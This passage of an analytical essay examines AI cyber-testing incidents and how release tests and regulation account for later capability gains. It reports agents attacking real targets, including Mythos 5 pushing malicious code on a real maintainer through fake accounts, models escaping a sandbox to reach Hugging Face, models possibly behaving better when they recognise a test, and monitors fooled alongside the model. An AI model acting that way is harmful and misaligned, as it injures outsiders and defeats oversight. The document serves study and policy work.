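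At first, Anthropic described these incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models. That diagnosis is reasonable in STAMP's terms, because the prompts gave the models a false process model and the constraint that should have kept them away from real companies was missing. Anthropic still believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated.

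But Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) gives the models much more of the blame. Anthropic originally said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their written reasoning. It found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task.

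The researchers restarted the runs from chosen points and edited the evidence the models had received. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, however, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model continued the attack in most of its reruns, so its earlier decision to stop looks less reassuring than it did in July.

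Anthropic also built a simulated version of a misconfigured test and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Since the setup was the same, the difference comes from the models. The newer ones attacked only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true here, so the 30% rate may not apply to the real internet.

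Both of Anthropic's diagnoses can be right. Isolation would have prevented these incidents whatever the models' tendencies, and a more cautious model would probably have done less damage even with the connection left on.

The model's abilities still matter when it is isolated. About a week before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI reported that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment, then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A barrier that contains one model may not contain one that is better at hacking, so engineers need to know what a model can do to judge whether the barrier is strong enough.

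### An internet connection left on deliberately

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute chose to give models open internet access and turn off the developers' cyber classifiers because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could achieve. Seven models attempted a challenge on simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations.

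Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 made by Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was among the 35 made by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

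The setup contributed. Nobody had told the agents not to involve outsiders, and AISI had no monitoring designed to catch this during a run. Some prompts also contained a mistake that made the challenge look impossible to solve as intended. But agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

The difference between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that the weights mattered, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

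Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, looked for the attack's causes by replaying it at AISI. They took the run to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its code and edited the scaffold's summary of the earlier work. The model then continued for up to 50 turns in a simulation with no internet connection.

The edits introduced as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Once there were about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. But it still continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only three of 25 runs.

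This experiment is evidence about both the setup and the model. A plain instruction prevented most of the attacks, so AISI might have avoided the incident by writing one. A model that reliably acted on its own answers wouldn't have needed the instruction, and would have followed it every time. An operator would normally put such a rule in the prompt, where it might work better than in a summary.

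Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with an opportunity to attack someone outside the exercise. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason in its written reasoning:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
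| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The range from 0% to 60% in the same scenarios is strong evidence that the weights affect what a system does, but weaker evidence that the newer Claude models are safer. Mythos 5 considered whether its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models may have behaved well because they recognised the test, in which case they could behave worse in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

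The two models that scored 0% probably did so for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as harmful or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into obstacles and might have attacked if doing so had been easier. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If so, better skills made these systems more hazardous even though no user wanted an attack.

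The setup was still at fault. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### Connecting the model to the system

McDermid and colleagues distinguish "upstream" safety, the work AI developers do on a general-purpose model, from "downstream" safety, the analysis of a product where it is used. Downstream analysis can be very specific. A humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on how hard it can push a frail resident, while in a factory the most important control may be a way to disable it before maintenance. Upstream work can't be that specific because the developer doesn't know where people will use the model.

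Some engineering standards do allow a component to have its own safety analysis, based on assumptions about how it will be used. One of the three engineers advised on such an analysis for an electric car motor and found it difficult, because carmakers could fit the motor to an axle or to individual wheels, in several arrangements. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

The paper suggests a way to include capabilities in a hazard analysis without treating them as hazards. Google DeepMind's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk if nobody adds safeguards. McDermid and colleagues compare these levels to what aircraft engineers call particular risks, such as a jet engine breaking apart and cutting fuel, power and hydraulic lines at once. Engineers study the engine to learn how it can break apart and the aircraft to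 learn what the fragments could hit.

They also propose borrowing the idea of a common cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 10% of runs and a monitor normally misses 5% of attacks. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of runs contain an unnoticed attack. If the reasoning that leads the model to attack also leads the monitor to approve every attack, the figure is 10%.

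Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, on the records of its incidents. The monitors caught every incident except Mythos 5's attack, which they would have missed because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked that attack, so a system with both safeguards would have been protected. Only tests with this particular model revealed that the same faulty reasoning could cause both the model and its separate monitor to fail, a weakness that a diagram of the system would not have shown.

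## What can tests and rules applied at release cover?

Developers do most of their testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. People then use the model for months or years, often in systems that didn't exist when the tests ended. A developer that treats a low score as a reason to release it is therefore also predicting how it will perform in those systems.

### The reasoning behind a release test

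The developer chooses a score that it would consider dangerous and argues that the model will stay below it:

measured score + allowance for poor elicitation + allowance for later improvement < danger threshold

The first allowance covers what the testers could have achieved on release day with a better scaffold or a bigger budget. The second covers scaffolds, tools and training methods that nobody has developed yet.

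Suppose a company tests a model on hacking tasks and considers a 50% success rate dangerous. The model solves 24% of the tasks in a simple scaffold with a limit of 5 million tokens. The company adds 8 percentage points to allow for poor elicitation and 10 for later improvement. The total is 42%, which is below 50%, so the company releases the model.

A year later, someone runs the same weights with 40 million tokens per attempt. That is three doublings, which add 15 points if each adds 5. A newly published scaffold adds another 14. The success rate is now 24 + 15 + 14 = 53%, which is over the threshold, although the weights haven't changed.

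Both allowances were too small, but only one of the mistakes was easy to avoid. Anyone could have paid for 40 million tokens on release day, so the company should have tested with that budget. It would have measured 39%. Adding 10 points for later improvement gives 49%, so even a two-point allowance for poor elicitation would have stopped the release. The new scaffold was harder to account for, because it hadn't been written yet and the company couldn't test it.

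The example assumes that the two gains simply add up, which they may not. Eli and Joel think one of the main things researchers still need to test is how well such improvements combine. They also argue that any assessment of the release or theft of a model's weights should allow for later improvements.

The threshold is uncertain too, because a benchmark measures the real danger only indirectly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score on them doesn't prove that the model has it.

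METR made an argument of this kind about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. It asked whether OpenAI's models might, within six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold or keep themselves running despite attempts to shut them down. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It projected OpenAI's past progress over those six months, using the high end of its estimates, and got a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thinks even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for either danger.

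This projection covers new models as well as better use of the existing one, so it doesn't show how much the existing model could gain from better use alone. Its upper estimate is about five times the measured horizon. That margin isn't obviously large, even for fixed weights, since AISI saw one model's horizon on hacking tasks grow sixfold when the budget grew 20-fold. But METR had already allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, and the model gained little beyond 5 million. METR also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which seemed to do worse than METR's own.

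METR's confidence that it hadn't missed much depended partly on assurances from OpenAI. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not independently verify these statements, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report.

### How much do tests miss?

A model might score low because its training taught it to hide a skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden skills without it. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough, and it sometimes recovered other hidden skills too. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no good examples.

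This helps testers who can fine-tune the model, but it has limits. Greenblatt and colleagues knew what they had hidden, and they warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without high-quality examples. People may be unable to write such examples for skills where the model is better than they are. Fine-tuning also tests for skills already in the weights, so it can't show what a better scaffold would add.

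Ordinary lack of effort in elicitation can matter as much as deliberate hiding. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) compares results from low and high elicitation. Starace cites its figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, 33% and 62.2%. The eight-point allowance in the invented example would have covered just over a quarter of that gap. But some of the gap may come from different weights, because the low figure is close to published scores for the older of the model's two versions.

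Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that by the start of 2026, simple agents would score 54% and the best agents 87%. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 77% in a very simple scaffold and only about four points more in Anthropic's own, so the forecast for simple agents was much too low. A developer that had copied its elicitation allowance from the older results would have set it too high for Opus 4.5, and one that had relied on the forecast would have underestimated the model itself.

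Absolute scores seem harder to predict than rankings. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga that covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. When the scaffolds changed, predictions of absolute scores got worse, but the rankings stayed stable. This is a problem for a release test, which compares an absolute score with a threshold. Stable rankings are more helpful to a developer that only wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than those already available, though models of similar strength can still switch ranks.

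Published research gives regulators an even less current picture. *Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor, examined 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. According to Starace, the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time of evaluation, a little more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150). Some of this lag can arise because researchers use older models, so a developer testing its newest model shouldn't use it as an elicitation allowance.

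Developers' own tests have had gaps as well. Anthropic (2026) records in its safety policy's update log that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models' capabilities, and began tracking such omissions.

### What companies promise to test

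Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with a very different version (2026). The table compares both versions with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* as it stood in 2025, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

| Rules | Scaffolds, tools and budgets in tests | Testing after release |
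|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Consider scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could use | After six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing specific | A report on the risks of all public models every three to six months |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Best available scaffolds, with a version that rarely refuses | After a significant change in how people can use the model |
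| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Suitable scaffolds and other additions | Regular tests of the strongest models |
| EU Code of Practice | Methods that match likely attackers and expected uses, including tools and run-time computation | When new tools, more computation or new uses undermine the earlier assessment |
| California | Nothing specific | New disclosures for a substantially modified model |

None of these rules sets a minimum number of tokens. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came closest by calling for 1% of compute to go to elicitation. It also required a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation. Anthropic dropped both figures in 2024. It said the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure for the margin, and admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold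 margin.

The 2025 policy replaced the figures with a description of the attacker. Testers had to assume that someone might steal the weights or get around the model's refusals, so they tested versions without safety training. They also had to leave a margin for improvements that a thief or a customer might make to the model in the following months, although Anthropic called the effects of these "very difficult" to estimate.

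The 2026 policy contains no such instructions. Anthropic instead promises to publish its evidence and reasoning in regular Risk Reports. Between reports, it must analyse any new model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, but not a new scaffold for an old model. The looser policy lets Anthropic adopt better tests without rewriting the rules, but outsiders can't tell beforehand how thorough the tests will be.

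Anthropic has also changed how it commits to respond to a bad test result. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The current policy still includes commitments to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development.

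OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states the elicitation problem most directly. It treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model, because scaffolds and methods keep improving. OpenAI adds safety margins but doesn't give their size. When it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as if it has.

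Some of OpenAI's thresholds describe a whole system. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had met this threshold "with the right tools and access". The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to its *Safety overview*, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections against harmful hacking, whether initiated by a user or by the model itself. OpenAI therefore responded to the test result by increasing control over use rather than permanently withdrawing the weights.

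These rules are still changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A test at release would have come too late for the models that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them internally when they did.

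Google DeepMind's framework allows for improvement between tests by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level, so that a warning comes before the model could reach that level. This works only if capabilities grow slowly enough between tests, but a good new scaffold can raise them suddenly.

### Models and systems under European law

The EU's AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to public safety, health or society. The Act's heaviest duties for systems depend mainly on what the systems are used for, such as hiring or policing.

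A company that builds a hacking scaffold around someone else's model could be covered by neither set of rules. It hasn't trained a model, and a tool for testing network security isn't clearly one of the Act's high-risk uses. Most of the responsibility for anticipating such a scaffold therefore stays with the model's developer.

The Code of Practice explains how developers can meet their duties. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show compliance another way. Under the Code, a developer's safety margin must allow for both poor elicitation and improvements after the assessment, as the formula does. The developer must also consider the scaffolds and tools that people already use with similar models. The Code covers later gains more fully than the other rules in the table, but it lets the developer choose the size of the margin.

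Someone who fine-tunes a model can become a provider with duties of their own. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For gpt-oss-120b, a third would be about 700,000 hours on an H100 chip. The $36 improvement of a hacking agent took eight H100 hours, though on a smaller model.

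The Commission's rule exempts thousands of small businesses from duties meant for large developers. But the amount of computation it measures is a poor guide to danger, because the effect of fine-tuning depends at least as much on the data. The rule also doesn't count scaffolds, no matter how much capability they add, because they involve no training.

### American disclosure and testing

California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, but it lets them choose their methods. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with this law and partly to meet the European Code, so the stricter European provisions may also affect how OpenAI tests the models Americans use.

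The federal government first gained access to models before release through voluntary agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, test major new models before and after release. Testing before release lets officials raise concerns while the developer can still delay the launch. Officials need continued access to test the models with scaffolds that appear later.

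Government testers can also cover risks that a company can't. OpenAI points out that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Even with access, officials still need suitable scaffolds, skilled staff and enough computation to test thoroughly.

### The dispute over training compute

A regulator can't test every model, so many rules begin with the amount of computation used in training. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law applies above 10^26. Developers can estimate this figure before training starts, when they don't yet have a model whose capabilities they can test.

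The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned about loss of control over AI, has proposed much stricter limits. Under its plan for an international agreement, as Ruiloba Portilla describes it, governments would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise those above 10^22. Post-training would have a separate limit of 10^23 operations, which would restrict developers that improve an existing base model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

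Ord objects that a developer could keep training computation below the limit and make up the difference with more computation at run time. On three benchmarks that Ruiloba Portilla cites, reasoning models did as well as ordinary models trained with ten times as much computation. At that ratio, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could match an ordinary one trained with 2 × 10^25, but only the ordinary model would exceed the EU's threshold.

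Ruiloba Portilla replies that using run-time computation in place of training takes more and more computation and eventually stops working. At the estimated rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations would need about 16,000 times as much run-time computation to perform like one trained with 10^27. The reply is fairly convincing for the hardest tasks but weaker for hacking tasks whose results a program can check, because repeated attempts at those can replace much more training. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis during a MIRI fellowship, but it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views.

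Ord's second objection is harder to answer. A developer could have a model use a lot of computation on difficult problems, train a new model of similar size on the best solutions, and repeat. Each model would then be better than the last without a much larger training run. Ruiloba Portilla finds that falling costs make this easier but can't tell from public data whether companies are doing it. The AI Act partly addresses the problem by counting computation used to generate training data before release, but this helps only if developers keep honest records.

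The thresholds can still identify the models that most need testing. They are least informative when the surrounding system supplies much of the skill. With Incalmo, small models attacked simulated networks about as well as large ones, and no threshold on the models' training would have detected that. The AI Act allows for such cases by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold after considering other evidence, including the tools the model can use.

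### Rules for the model or rules for its use

The best argument for regulating models is that only a few companies can train the strongest ones, while almost anyone can write a scaffold. Inspectors can visit those companies, but not every person who connects a model to a command line. The timing of regulation also matters, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

The main difficulty is that developers have to judge systems that don't exist yet. If they set the allowance for later improvement too low, they will release dangerous models. If they set it high enough to cover every possible scaffold, they may withhold models that defenders could use to repair software. Better testing reduces the first allowance in the formula but can do little to reduce the second.

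Regulating use avoids much of this guesswork. A company that runs an agent can see its tools, its permissions and the computers it contacts. The same command may be part of an authorised security test on one network and a crime on another, and testing the model before release can't show which it will be. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, model hosts, businesses that deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI would benefit from sharing the burden, but each of these groups controls something the others don't.

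Criminals, however, won't follow rules about use, and they can run open-weight models on their own machines. The size of the strongest open models offers some protection. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 2.8 trillion weights, or about 1.4 trillion bytes even at four bits each. Just holding them in memory would take 18 H100 chips, so many attackers would need to rent computers from a company that could check its customers. But smaller models run on much cheaper hardware, and a host that inspects everyone's work would intrude on many innocent users.

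How a developer releases a model also determines how much later improvement the developer has to predict. Suppose the 14-point gain from better scaffolds in the invented example arrives evenly over a year. If the developer hosts the model, retests it every three months and can block dangerous uses immediately, it has to allow for only 3.5 points of improvement between tests. If it publishes the weights, or a thief takes them, it has to allow for all the improvement that arrives while anyone is still using the model. At the same rate, that would be 28 points after two years.
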